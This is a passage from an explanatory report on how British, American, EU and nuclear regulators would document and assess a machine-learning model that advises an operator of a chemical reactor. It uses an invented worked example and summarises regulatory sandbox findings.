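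The manual does show how an assessor can deal with new technology in the meantime. Where an operator has used no recognised standard for mechanical equipment, HSE expects the safety report to explain how the operator knows the equipment is fit for purpose, and to describe any design reviews. HSE wrote this rule for steel vessels, but it would work well for the network because it requires the operator to justify the equipment without assuming that a suitable standard exists.

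HSE also follows the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. With an ML component, the supplier may create much of the risk, while COMAH makes the site's operator responsible for the safety report. An operator that rents a model has this duty even if the supplier tells it little about the training data.

### SAFEHAZ and the guidance still to come

HSE has a research project on this subject called SAFEHAZ (Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments), led by Martin Thomson and Richard Waine, from HSE's Science and Research Centre and the consultancy Emlyn Square. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, it was one of 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications to receive a seed grant of up to £200,000. The institute expected the projects to produce results over the following 12 months.

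HSE does not appear to have published a SAFEHAZ report as of early December 2026. Its page on AI refers to completed research, supported by the institute, on the "Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications". This is probably SAFEHAZ under another title, but the page gives no findings. The page's December 2025 version described the institute's funding as paying for a feasibility study on AI in the supply chain for net-zero technologies. Without a report, it is hard to tell whether the project changed direction or whether these are different descriptions of related work.

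HSE's priorities for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, but HSE doesn't seem to have issued it yet. The nearest thing in 2026 is a project with two industry bodies on collaborative robots, which work alongside people. HSE's *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance* (2026) announced the project on 10 June. It may help factories that use robot arms, but it is unlikely to help an assessor decide whether a neural network belongs in a safety report.

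Another HSE project, ThinkSHARP, is more relevant to the reactor's problems. It studies how "cognitive offloading", or leaving mental work to a machine, affects people in major-hazard industries. As part of this project, Emlyn Square ran the survey that HSE advertised in spring 2026. The survey could show how often people rely on AI for safety decisions, but not whether they would notice a bad answer, so the reactor's company would still need its own simulator trials for SR-4.

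Norway's offshore regulator also commissioned DNV's *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), which reviews risks and good practice in the petroleum industry, with particular attention to uses of AI that could lead to a major accident.

### The reactor's network in a COMAH report

If the reactor's site is upper-tier, the company could cover the network in its safety report under the existing headings of Schedule 3, without waiting for new guidance. The details below are again invented, and they assume that the company has added the interlock and given the trip its own sensor.

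| Place in Schedule 3 | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Management (2) | A named engineer approves each new version of the network. Operators practise with falsely low estimates on a simulator. |
| Activities and sources of risk (4a) | An operator sets the reactor's feed rate using an estimate from a trained model (D-1, version 2.3). A runaway is possible if more than 80 kilograms of feed remain unreacted. |
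| Operating methods (4b) | The operator uses the estimate only with tested catalyst A, at 60–80 °C and within the recipe's feed limit. If the estimate is missing, the operator stops the feed until the laboratory has measured the contents. |
| Substances (4c) | How the feed reacts with fresh and aged catalyst, and how much heat it releases. |
| Scenarios (5a) | Runaway after an underestimate. Causes: H-1 to H-4. Estimated frequency: no more than once in 100,000 years, if the network makes a dangerous underestimate in no more than 1 batch in 100. |
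| Past accidents (5c) | Runaways in similar reactions, and incidents elsewhere in which operators relied on a wrong calculated value. |
| Safety equipment (5d) | The feed interlock (D-5) and the high-temperature trip, with the identifier of every sensor and valve. |
| Limiting the consequences (6a) | The relief system. |

Training data has no obvious place in this list. The company could mention it beside the scenario's frequency, because that figure depends on the network's error rate. A sentence or two listing the batches the developers used and those they removed would be enough. The full record can stay on site as long as the report identifies the record's version.

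The table also scatters the network across several parts of the report, and different specialists will read them. A human factors assessor may concentrate on the operator, while a control engineer checks the trip and the interlock. To keep the parts connected, the company could include a short statement wherever the runaway scenario appears:

> The operator sets the feed rate using an estimate from a trained model (D-1, version 2.3). The estimate can be too low while every reading looks normal, which could lead to a runaway. The feed interlock (D-5) and the high-temperature trip don't use the model or share its sensors. Technicians calibrate the interlock's flow meter against a separate reference instrument.

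This would give an assessor the "direct link" that HSE asks for in its control guidance, and something specific to check on a visit. The four sentences might prompt awkward questions, but the questions would be much more awkward if the assessor learned about the network only after an accident. HSE allows the depth of a report to vary with the hazard, and expects much less from a simple chemical warehouse than from a refinery, but four sentences are a small addition for a scenario that could destroy the reactor. The company has to review the report anyway, because COMAH requires a review at least every five years and before any change with significant consequences for major hazards.

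## Rules that require the documents but no overall safety argument

If the reactor were in Texas instead of Britain, its operator would have to produce many of the same documents, but no law would require an argument that the plant as a whole is acceptably safe. The main American rule is the process safety management standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued in 1992. The current text is in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. The standard applies to processes with at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. A reactor that meets neither test is exempt, even if its ingredients can react violently.

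### Description first, by law

US employers must finish compiling written process safety information before they carry out any process hazard analysis. A company that does the analysis first has broken the law, and an inspector can establish this by comparing two dates. British companies usually work in this order anyway.

The one exception is that a company may develop the technical information about a process alongside the analysis if the original information no longer exists. This helps the owner of an old plant whose design file has disappeared, but probably not a company whose software supplier never handed over the training record, because that information still exists somewhere.

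The standard groups the required information under three headings.

| Required information | Entries for the reactor | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: toxicity, exposure limits, physical properties, reactivity, corrosivity, stability, effects of foreseeable accidental mixing | How the feed reacts and how much heat it releases | Which catalysts the training data covered |
| Technology: flow diagram, process chemistry, maximum inventory, safe upper and lower limits, consequences of deviations | Catalyst A; 60–80 °C; the recipe's cap on the feed rate | The network's operating domain; how often each condition occurs |
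| Equipment: construction materials, piping and instrumentation diagrams, electrical classification, relief and ventilation design, design codes, material and energy balances, safety systems | Thermocouple T-101, the trip, the feed interlock, the relief system | Software, model versions, alarm thresholds |

The network would fit best under "safety systems", where the standard's examples include interlocks and detection systems. But a company that regards it as a production aid could leave it out and still have an entry under every heading. Catalyst A has to appear under process chemistry, so the file would contain the fact most relevant to the network, but nobody would have to record that the network depends on it.

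The company must also document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The network has no standard equivalent to IEC 61511, which covers the trip, so the company has another reason to leave the network off the list.

The hazard analysis can use HAZOP, FMEA, a fault tree, a checklist or an equivalent method, so STPA might qualify. The team has to consider previous incidents, human factors, what happens when controls fail, and how the controls relate to one another. The relationships between controls would be a good reason to ask what else T-101 supplies. The team only has to evaluate the effects of failed controls qualitatively, so it wouldn't have to do the calculation that put the reactor's accident rate at 45 times the target. The team must include someone who has worked with the process and someone who knows the analysis method,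 but it doesn't need anyone who understands trained models.

Some of the later duties suit the network better. The maintenance rules cover controls, including sensors, alarms, interlocks and "monitoring devices". Each test record must give the date, the tester's name, the result, and a serial number or other identifier for the equipment. If the network counts as a monitoring device, its version number is the obvious identifier, and an inspector could use it to spot test results from an older model. The operator's fallback belongs in the written operating procedures, which the employer must certify each year as current. Workers and their representatives also have a right to see the hazard analysis and the information behind it.

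The company keeps these documents on site, and OSHA doesn't approve them before the plant starts operating. The hazard analysis must "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards", but the standard doesn't define how much risk may remain or require anyone to explain why the controls are sufficient.

### The plan that goes to the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel programme to protect people and the environment beyond site boundaries. According to Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information*, the EPA adopted OSHA's requirements in 1996 with minor changes, so that one accident prevention programme could satisfy both agencies. The EPA's programme covers about 11,500 facilities, according to its *Fact Sheet*.

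The eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* contains almost the same list of process safety information and adds that the operator must keep it up to date. It also requires the operator to submit a risk management plan. For a process in the strictest category, the plan gives the date and method of the latest hazard analysis, the major hazards, and the controls, mitigation systems and detection systems in use. Much of the rest of the plan is dates, such as when the company last reviewed its training programme.

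The plan also describes a worst-case release. For a vessel, the operator generally assumes that the largest amount the vessel can hold escapes, whatever the cause. This is useful for emergency planning, but the result is the same whether or not the operator uses a neural network to help run the reactor.

The person who signs the plan certifies that the information is true, accurate and complete, not that the risk is acceptable. The reactor's plan could truthfully list a runaway reaction as a hazard and alarms and a trip as controls, even though a frozen T-101 could defeat both controls. An EPA audit checks the plan against the rules on what it must contain, so it might not reveal the problem either.

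According to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), the EPA expanded these rules in 2017, removed or modified many of the additions in 2019, and restored and extended many of them in 2024. Most of the resulting lawsuits are still pending. The main 2024 additions have a compliance date of 10 May 2027. They include third-party audits, analysis of the root causes of accidents, consideration of safer technologies, and backup power for equipment that monitors for accidental releases. The backup power requirement might cover the server that runs the reactor's network if an inspector accepted that the network helps prevent releases.

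EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposes another reversal. It would drop the backup power requirement and most of the safer-technology requirements, and either drop or narrow the third-party audits. It would also drop the duty to look for gaps between current codes and those a plant was built to. The proposal would retain the duty to keep process safety information up to date, which matters more for the reactor than anything it would remove.

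In August, the law firm Spencer Fane reported in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that the comment period had closed and a final rule was likely before the end of the year. The changes were still a proposal on 24 September, when the environmental law group Earthjustice published *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. The 2027 date applies until a final rule takes effect.

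### When the EU would call the network high-risk

Unlike the American rules, which regulate the plant, the EU's AI Act regulates the AI system. The Act's scope article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. A British firm that sold the reactor's network to a plant in Rotterdam would therefore have to work out whether the network is "high-risk", because most of the Act's documentation duties depend on that classification.

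Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include chemical works or refineries. A model that prevents a waterworks from adding too much chlorine could therefore be high-risk, while one that protects a reactor at a chemical works might not be.

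According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the listed EU product laws and requires third-party assessment. The listed laws cover pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants. If a manufacturer sold a pressure-relief device in which a trained model controlled when the valve opened, the model would probably be high-risk. The Seveso III Directive, which regulates sites rather than products, isn't on the list.

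The reactor's network is separate software that advises an operator, so it probably isn't a component of any listed product. Even if the site holds enough dangerous material to require a full safety report, the AI Act's high-risk duties might not apply to the network.

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under its introductory text, a system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users or optimise performance do not count. Classification therefore depends heavily on how the supplier describes the product. A supplier might market the reactor's network as a way to shorten batches, while the plant's HAZOP team lists the network's estimate as a safeguard.

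Assisting and optimising functions seem to avoid automatic high-risk duties only if their failure creates no health or safety risk, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an account of the political agreement in May. The reactor's network would fail that condition, because a dangerous underestimate can start a runaway. Failing it would matter only if the network were part of a listed product or use.

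### New dates, and a separate route for machinery

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A European Parliament summary gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (originally August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products (originally August 2027). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the narrower definition of "safety component".

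The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list, where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, explains that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do this and that the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's. In principle, a manufacturer will then need one assessment instead of two.

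This affects process plants because they contain compressors, mixers and, increasingly, robots. An engineer now designing a machine-learned shutdown system for a compressor can't read the final requirements, but can reasonably expect them to resemble Article 9 of the AI Act and the articles that follow it.

### What the technical file contains

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life. The provider has to:

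- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- evaluate them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse
- take account of what monitoring reveals after the sale
- adopt measures that make the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall
- test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance

SR-1, which allows a dangerous underestimate in no more than 1 batch in 100, is the kind of threshold the article refers to. The judgement about overall remaining risk also comes closer to a safety case than anything in the American rules. But the provider only has to make the judgement, not set out the claims and evidence that lead to it.

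Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the AI system's design or by supplying technical information. The remedy for H-4 was a second temperature sensor for the trip, which has nothing to do with how the network works. A supplier could comply fully with Article 9 without learning that the trip and the network shared a thermocouple.

The technical documentation listed in Annex IV covers much of what the American list omits. The file must give the system's purpose and version, the hardware and software it interacts with, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. It must record where the training data came from, how the developers selected and cleaned them, and what the input data should look like. It must also include human oversight measures, known limitations, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For the reactor,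 the file would include the 1,200 batches, catalyst A and the 18 batches that developers removed. Smaller companies can submit a simpler version, which may matter because the firm that trained the network could easily be small.

The plant's operator doesn't automatically receive this file. The provider keeps it for the authorities and gives the operator instructions for use, which include the system's limitations and relevant information about the training data. These instructions might be enough to describe the operating domain, but an operator who wants to know about the 18 batches may have to require the provider to disclose this in the contract.

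### The same reactor under three rules

The table shows which parts of the reactor's file each set of rules would require. The last column assumes that the network is high-risk, which it probably isn't.

| Part of the file | OSHA, kept on site | EPA plan, sent to the agency | EU technical file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process chemistry and piping diagram | Yes | No | No |
| Model version | Not listed | No | Yes |
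| Training data and operating domain | Not listed | No | Yes |
| T-101's link to the trip | Yes, on the piping diagram | No | No |
| T-101's link to the network | Not listed | No | Yes, as an input |
| Hazard records H-1 to H-4 | Yes | Major hazards only | Risks the supplier can reduce |
| Log of clean batches | If the network is a monitoring device | No | Yes |
| Operator tasks and fallback | Yes | Date of last review only | Yes, as human oversight |
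| Estimated accident rate | No | No | No |
| Claims C-1 to C-11 | No | No | No |

The claims in a safety case for the reactor would rely on every row. Two of the rows are about the thermocouple T-101. The OSHA file shows that it supplies the trip, and the EU file would show that it supplies the network, but neither set of rules requires anyone to consider the two facts together.

Suppose an OSHA inspector had visited before the company gave the trip its own sensor. The process safety information was complete, the HAZOP was less than five years old, H-1 to H-3 all listed the trip as a safeguard, and technicians had tested it on schedule. The inspector could have ticked every item even though the company had overlooked the danger in H-4 and nobody had worked out how often the reactor might explode.

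A safety case could have contained the same mistake, but it would have stated in writing that the safeguards were independent, so a reviewer could have asked for evidence. The OSHA file would have listed the safeguards and left that assumption implicit.

Inspectors benefit differently, because a breach is easy to prove. If the hazard analysis is six years old or a test record is missing, the company has little room to argue. An assessor who finds a safety argument unconvincing has to explain why, and the company may have more specialists than the regulator. This difference is larger for machine learning, because few inspectors can judge whether 1,200 batches are representative, but anyone can check whether the file describes them.

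### Lists or goals?

The main difference between the American and British approaches is whether the company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The American approach is often called prescriptive and the British one goal-setting, but the contrast is less sharp than those words suggest. OSHA prescribes documents and activities but leaves most of the engineering to the company, and its phrase about good engineering practices is itself a goal. British assessors also work from long lists of criteria.

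The 2026 proposal has revived a related argument about how detailed the rules should be. The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents chemical manufacturers, welcomed the proposal as a return to a "data-driven, performance-focused approach". The EPA argues that there may be no data to show that some of the requirements it wants to remove would reduce accidental releases. It expects the changes to save about $235–242 million a year, or roughly $20,000 per facility.

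Earthjustice wants to keep the detailed rules. It counts more than 2,800 incidents at regulated facilities since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage. The damage averages about $300 million a year, so the requirements would have to prevent more than three quarters of it to pay for themselves on property alone. This calculation leaves out the deaths, the injuries and the 764,019 people who had to evacuate or shelter, and one very large accident could change the result. Accidents still happen under the rules, but the figures don't measure how many more would happen without them.

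The EPA's demand for data is reasonable in principle but hard to meet, and it would be hard to meet for safety cases too. Earthjustice counts roughly 130 incidents a year. A rule that prevented a tenth of them would reduce the total to about 117, but chance alone typically moves the yearly figure by about 11 in either direction. Researchers would need many years of stable rules to detect the effect, and many of the 2017 provisions never took effect.

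After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, investigators at the US Chemical Safety Board argued for a safety case system for refineries. In 2017, California instead adopted stricter process safety rules that required more analyses.

A list of required documents can become outdated, which is its main weakness for machine learning. OSHA wrote its list of process safety information when few plants had anything like the reactor's network, and three decades later a company can satisfy it without mentioning a trained model. The main advantage of a list is how easily one more item would correct this. OSHA could require the version, inputs, training data and operating domain of any trained model that controls equipment or informs an operator's decisions. That would fill most of the gaps in the OSHA column, although the company still wouldn't have to show that the remaining risk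 was acceptable.

Given the EPA's record since 2017, such a line could take years to adopt and might not last. Meanwhile, nothing in the standard prevents a company from adding the network to its process safety information before the next hazard analysis.

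## What nuclear regulators require and have found about AI

Unlike OSHA, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, requires an overall safety argument as well as the documents behind it. A licence condition requires a safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles set out what it looks for, and a series of guides explains to inspectors how to apply them.

In June 2026, ONR replaced its 2022 guide on the purpose, scope and content of safety cases with *Safety cases* (2026), which removes much of the repetition but keeps the same basic standards. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), the aim is to make safety cases a practical tool for managing risk again. An appendix to the new guide describes how the RAF's Nimrod safety case fell far short of this aim. The full case could be read at only one computer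 terminal, and operators at RAF Kinloss didn't know it existed.

### What ONR expects of the description

Under Principle SC.4, which ONR quotes in the 2022 guide, a safety case should be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". The 2026 guide lists nine qualities of a good safety case, five of which affect what the description of a plant with a trained model should contain.

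| Quality | What ONR expects | What this would mean for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The case represents the plant as it is now, including past modifications | The version and alarm threshold in use today |
| Complete | It covers every operating mode, including shutdown and maintenance | What the model does during start-up or while a technician replaces a sensor |
| Integrated | It identifies dependencies on other facilities and services | The plant database, the network connection and any remote server |
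| Evidential | It states the key assumptions and how much depends on them | The catalyst, and the mix of conditions in the test data |
| Implementable | It sets out operating limits, maintenance and training | An operating domain that operators can check |

The guide also lists signs that a safety case is inaccurate. For example, the people who wrote the case may not know the plant well, or may have considered each modification separately and overlooked their combined effect.

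Nuclear operators usually connect the description to the hazards through a fault schedule. For each fault that could start an accident, this table gives the frequency, the consequences if no safeguard worked, the safety functions needed, and the equipment and human actions that provide them. If the chemical reactor were on a nuclear site, a dangerous underestimate would need its own row even if the trip would stop the feed, because the row has to show what would happen without the trip.

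The new paragraph on AI in the 2026 guide covers the use of AI to produce the safety case, such as drafting the text with a language model. The duty holder should say where it has used AI and check the results. ONR explains in its consultation document that it has used AI to help redraft its own Safety Assessment Principles (ONR, 2026). An inspector assessing a neural network in the plant still depends mainly on guidance for conventional software.

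### The two-part test for software

Principle ESS.27 covers safety systems whose reliability depends heavily on software. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) explains that such systems are usually too complex for traditional reliability assessment, so the duty holder has to justify them in two ways.

The first is "production excellence". The developers must follow accepted standards, work under a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system must check it against its specification. The second is independent confidence-building, in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, its production process and the tests. If this team finds many faults, the inspector should doubt the production process too.

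The first part would be hard to meet with a trained network, because few accepted standards apply to it and its training data serve as its specification. The second part would be easier. An independent team could run its own batches, measure the unreacted feed in a laboratory and compare the results with the network's estimates. ONR highly recommends this kind of statistical testing, and it lets duty holders compensate for weaknesses in production if they can justify the measures they choose.

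The guide limits how much reliability a duty holder can claim. Without a robust justification, inspectors should accept a probability of failure on demand no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system. Even with such a justification, they should currently accept no better than 1 in 10,000 for any single system. For several weak systems combined, they should accept no better than about 1 in 10. Two systems at 0.3 would roughly reach that limit, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A third would lower the calculated figure to 0.027, but all three could contain the same software mistake.

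If the reactor's feed interlock ran on a computer, its target of 1 failure in 20 would require both parts of the test. The network might not need them, because the threshold for control systems and similar equipment is a claim of fewer than 0.3 failures a year, and SR-1 allows the network about four dangerous underestimates a year. The company claims such low reliability for the network that most of the scrutiny would fall on the interlock, which is sensible as long as the interlock is independent.

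### Three regulators, four boxes

In September 2024, ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises it as a set of high-level principles. They cover the use of existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management of the AI throughout its life, and documentation of the safety argument.

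The three regulators sort AI systems into four categories by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be, two questions that people easily confuse. The reactor's network, for example, has very little autonomy because it only displays a number, but its failure could contribute to an explosion.

The boxes don't show whether anyone would notice a failure. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, adds this in a second grid:

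| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Failures are undetectable | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |

A plausible but low estimate of unreacted feed would put the reactor's network in the high-risk cell. The interlock lowers the network's risk to medium because the interlock can detect the build-up without the estimate. Adelard's separate scale for autonomy rates a system that only provides information as low risk, but Adelard warns that such a system can still be dangerous if it misleads operators about critical decisions.

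### The 2023 sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is an exercise in which regulators and duty holders work through a proposed use of a new technology, without the regulators making a decision about it. ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the nuclear industry's first, which examined two applications of AI in 2023.

In one application, a model would help inspectors find defects in plant structures before they failed. Human inspectors, with help from modelling, detect about 90% of defects. The model could recommend places to inspect or have the authority to decide that some places need no inspection. In the other application, robot arms would handle highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure that technicians normally reach into through fitted gloves. The AI would either give a remote operator physical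 feedback to prevent collisions or carry out whole tasks under supervision.

Adelard drew up a mock safety case to structure the discussion. Its main claims were:

- The system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
  - The system meets its requirements.
    - It meets them initially.
    - It will continue to meet them.
  - Meeting the requirements is enough to make the system acceptable.
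    - The safety, security and environmental requirements are sufficiently defined.

The last two claims cover what AMLAS assumes, namely that someone has already identified the right requirements.

The participants did not think anyone could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. They recommended setting its probability of failure to 1 where failure could have significant consequences. For the glovebox, the main engineering solution was a containment strong enough to withstand the worst blow from the robot arm, whatever the AI did.

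Applied literally to the reactor, this rule would mean a dangerous underestimate in all 400 batches a year. With the operator, trip, relief system and interlock as before, the calculation becomes:

400 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.001

That is 100 times the target. To meet the target through the interlock alone, the company would need an interlock that failed no more than 1 time in 2,000. The rule is probably too strict for a network with one output that a laboratory can check, but it shows how much of the safety argument depends on the 1-in-100 figure.

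The participants also thought it would be difficult to train an AI system to recognise a failed camera or light, so they wanted conventional protection against such faults. They suggested that users start with a "spirit of distrust" towards the AI, but expected this to be hard to maintain because people tend to trust technology.

### Weld radiographs

The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR led it with the Environment Agency, HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The duty holders were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station. ONR counts more than 20 participants from ten organisations.

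For each use case, the participants held two-hour technical workshops, a half-day session to choose the hardest questions, and a full-day meeting in person to discuss them. They again used a mock safety case, with much the same claims about the requirements. They considered only models that perform a single task and stop learning before use.

The first use case was the inspection of weld radiographs, images similar to X-rays that can reveal pores, wormholes and places where the metal did not fuse. A missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. One AI component would separate films that show defects from those that don't, and a second would decide which defects needed action.

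The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning as the count of clean batches, finding 29 defects in 29 trials would be enough. With one miss, the developers would need 46 trials. Because both components have to work for the system to succeed, the pair would detect only 81% of actionable defects if each independently handled 90% correctly.

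The choice of test films matters as much as their number. A perfect score on 29 large pores would show little about lack of fusion. The developers also train and test the models without any normal images, so those tests can't show how often the system would flag a sound weld, which could cause unnecessary work.

The report describes the radiographer's role in two ways. In one, the radiographer reviews every film the AI flags as having an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared ones. In the other, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions. Neither approach would catch many missed defects unless the radiographer rechecked a large share of the cleared films. If the AI clears two films that show actionable defects, a radiographer who rechecks one cleared film in 20 has only about a 10% chance of seeing either.

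### Nuclear waste

The second use case covered two tasks in waste management. In the first, a model would use video of sludge being dropped to measure how it deforms, which indicates how runny it is. An operator would use the result to decide how far to fill a storage skip. The developers have not yet created the training data, but will probably do it by dropping materials with known properties on a test rig.

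The preliminary target is to characterise at least two out of every three drops correctly, in sets of three. This could mean that every set must contain at least two correct results, or that two thirds of all drops must be correct on average. A model that is right two thirds of the time would meet the second requirement, but if its errors are independent, about 26% of sets would contain fewer than two correct results.

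This is a small example of one of the project's main findings. ONR warns that when requirements are incomplete, "risk assessment lacks a clear reference point", which makes failures harder to identify. If the developers and the skip operator interpret the target differently, they could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model had failed.

In the second task, a model would pick out particular items from mixed waste so that intermediate-level and less radioactive waste can go to different places. People currently do this by eye and with gamma checks, without miscategorizing any waste. The model detects about 80% of the items, and a separate, non-AI gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items the model identifies.

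The detector should catch harmless objects that the model picks out by mistake. But if the waste contains 1,000 target items, the model will miss about 200, and the detector won't check those unless it also scans everything left behind. The danger depends on where the remaining waste goes. If it all goes to storage for the more radioactive category, the misses mainly cost money, but if it goes to a low-level waste site, some of it could be in the wrong place. The published description doesn't specify whether the detector scans the remaining waste or where that waste goes, so a full system description would need to.

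The industry is interested in AI because it could save money. The estimated savings are about £20 million for weld inspection on a typical new power station, £100–500 million for the sludge system and more than £400 million for sorting.

### Small roles, new settings and outside suppliers

In some of these uses, the ML component played only a minor part in the safety case because other steps partly compensated for its failures. ONR therefore wants duty holders to decide early what the component is for, what people will do and which other safeguards remain. These decisions also determine how much evidence the component needs. A model that helps a radiographer prioritise films needs much less evidence than one that rules out films without human review.

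Reusing a model in a new setting requires a new assessment, even if the task looks the same. For example, a model trained on Hinkley Point C's welds might perform worse on a submarine's, because the metal thickness or the radiography equipment could differ. The 2023 participants would have assumed that the old training data were inadequate unless the duty holder showed otherwise. ONR now adds that general lessons from the first use can speed up the second, although they may be less helpful if the new system relies more on the AI.

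Duty holders may also struggle to get evidence from suppliers, who can treat models and training data as intellectual property. ONR expects the duty holder to know enough to judge what it is buying, but notes that the nuclear sector has few people with these skills. The duty holder remains legally responsible, so it needs to agree access to evidence and control over updates early in the contract. The sandbox tested this problem only to a limited extent, because the weld system is an in-house project and the developers of the sludge system also plan to work in-house.

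### Adelard's four stages

Adelard proposes that the nuclear industry start with simple, less critical uses and gain experience before trying harder ones. Its route map has four stages:

| Stage | Examples | What the duty holder has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal safety risk | Maintenance predictions, a chat assistant for designers | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| 2. Some safety risk, limited by the wider system | An AI controller with hard limits on its output | Conventional safeguards can detect and stop most failures |
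| 3. Some safety risk that is hard to limit | An autonomous system with a safe state, checked by a simpler model | The consequences of failure are tolerable |
| 4. Safety-critical, with restrictions | AI whose failure would significantly affect a safety function | The remaining risk is ALARP despite the AI's limitations |

The reactor's network would be at stage 2 with its interlock. Without the interlock it would be at stage 4, because a runaway reaction is too serious for stage 3. The stage therefore depends on the plant around the model as well as on the model, and a duty holder can sometimes reach an easier stage by adding a safeguard such as a valve.

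Stage 1 can be harder than it looks because AI can affect safety indirectly. A maintenance model has no direct control over the plant, but if it wrongly predicts that a pump is healthy, technicians may inspect the pump less often. Adelard also warns that frequent false alarms from a non-safety system can strain operators and other equipment. The duty holder has to consider these effects before claiming that the AI can't interfere with safety.

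The research programme has three overlapping phases. The first identifies gaps over one to two years. The second supports initial low-integrity uses within five years, and the third deals with more complex and critical systems over three to ten years. Adelard drew up the original route map in 2021. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still in the early stages of the first phase.

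### Does the existing framework fit AI?

ONR's 2026 sandbox report found no fundamental reason the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it states that its findings are not a formal regulatory position. An independent team would assess any real application, and the result would depend on the detailed design.

The same report summarises Adelard's 2026 research for ONR, which found that nobody had yet identified suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. This finding is about the evidence, so it is consistent with the earlier one about the rules. A law that requires a duty holder to show that risks are ALARP is compatible with almost any technology, including one whose risks nobody can yet show to be ALARP.

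The first finding is therefore encouraging mainly for uses like those in the sandbox, where other steps limit the damage from a wrong answer. It is weak evidence about a model whose failure could directly cause a release. The project also aimed to accelerate the use of AI, although the report is open about the difficulties. ONR sees signs that good system architecture could make some applications of AI demonstrably safe. In practice, this would probably mean relying mainly on conventional equipment for safety, as with the glovebox's containment.

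The detailed guidance fits AI less well than the law does. Adelard wants the Safety Assessment Principles to cover data and suggests that, for AI, more detailed claims and evidence replace the two-part software test. The 2023 participants thought models that keep learning could conflict with ONR's current guidance on plant modifications and operating instructions. ONR consulted on revised principles from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and planned to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR is open to a later revision for changes that need more time.

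Duty holders can collect evidence in the meantime. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them if experience shows that they are unnecessary. For the welds, the system could run while radiographers still examined every film. If 2% of films showed actionable defects, the developers would need about 1,450 films to collect 29 that did. They would also need another way to inspect at least some of the welds, because comparing the system only with the radiographers would not reveal defects that both had missed.

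## Keeping the documents true after a change

The reactor's system description can stop being true in three ways. An engineer may modify the plant, for example by moving a thermocouple or buying a different catalyst. The developers may retrain the network, or a supplier may update it. Or the incoming data may drift without anyone deciding to change anything, as a flow meter wears or the catalyst ages in storage.

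Process companies control plant modifications through management of change, a procedure for reviewing and approving a modification before anyone makes it. In the United States, according to the eCFR, the review must cover the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before start-up.

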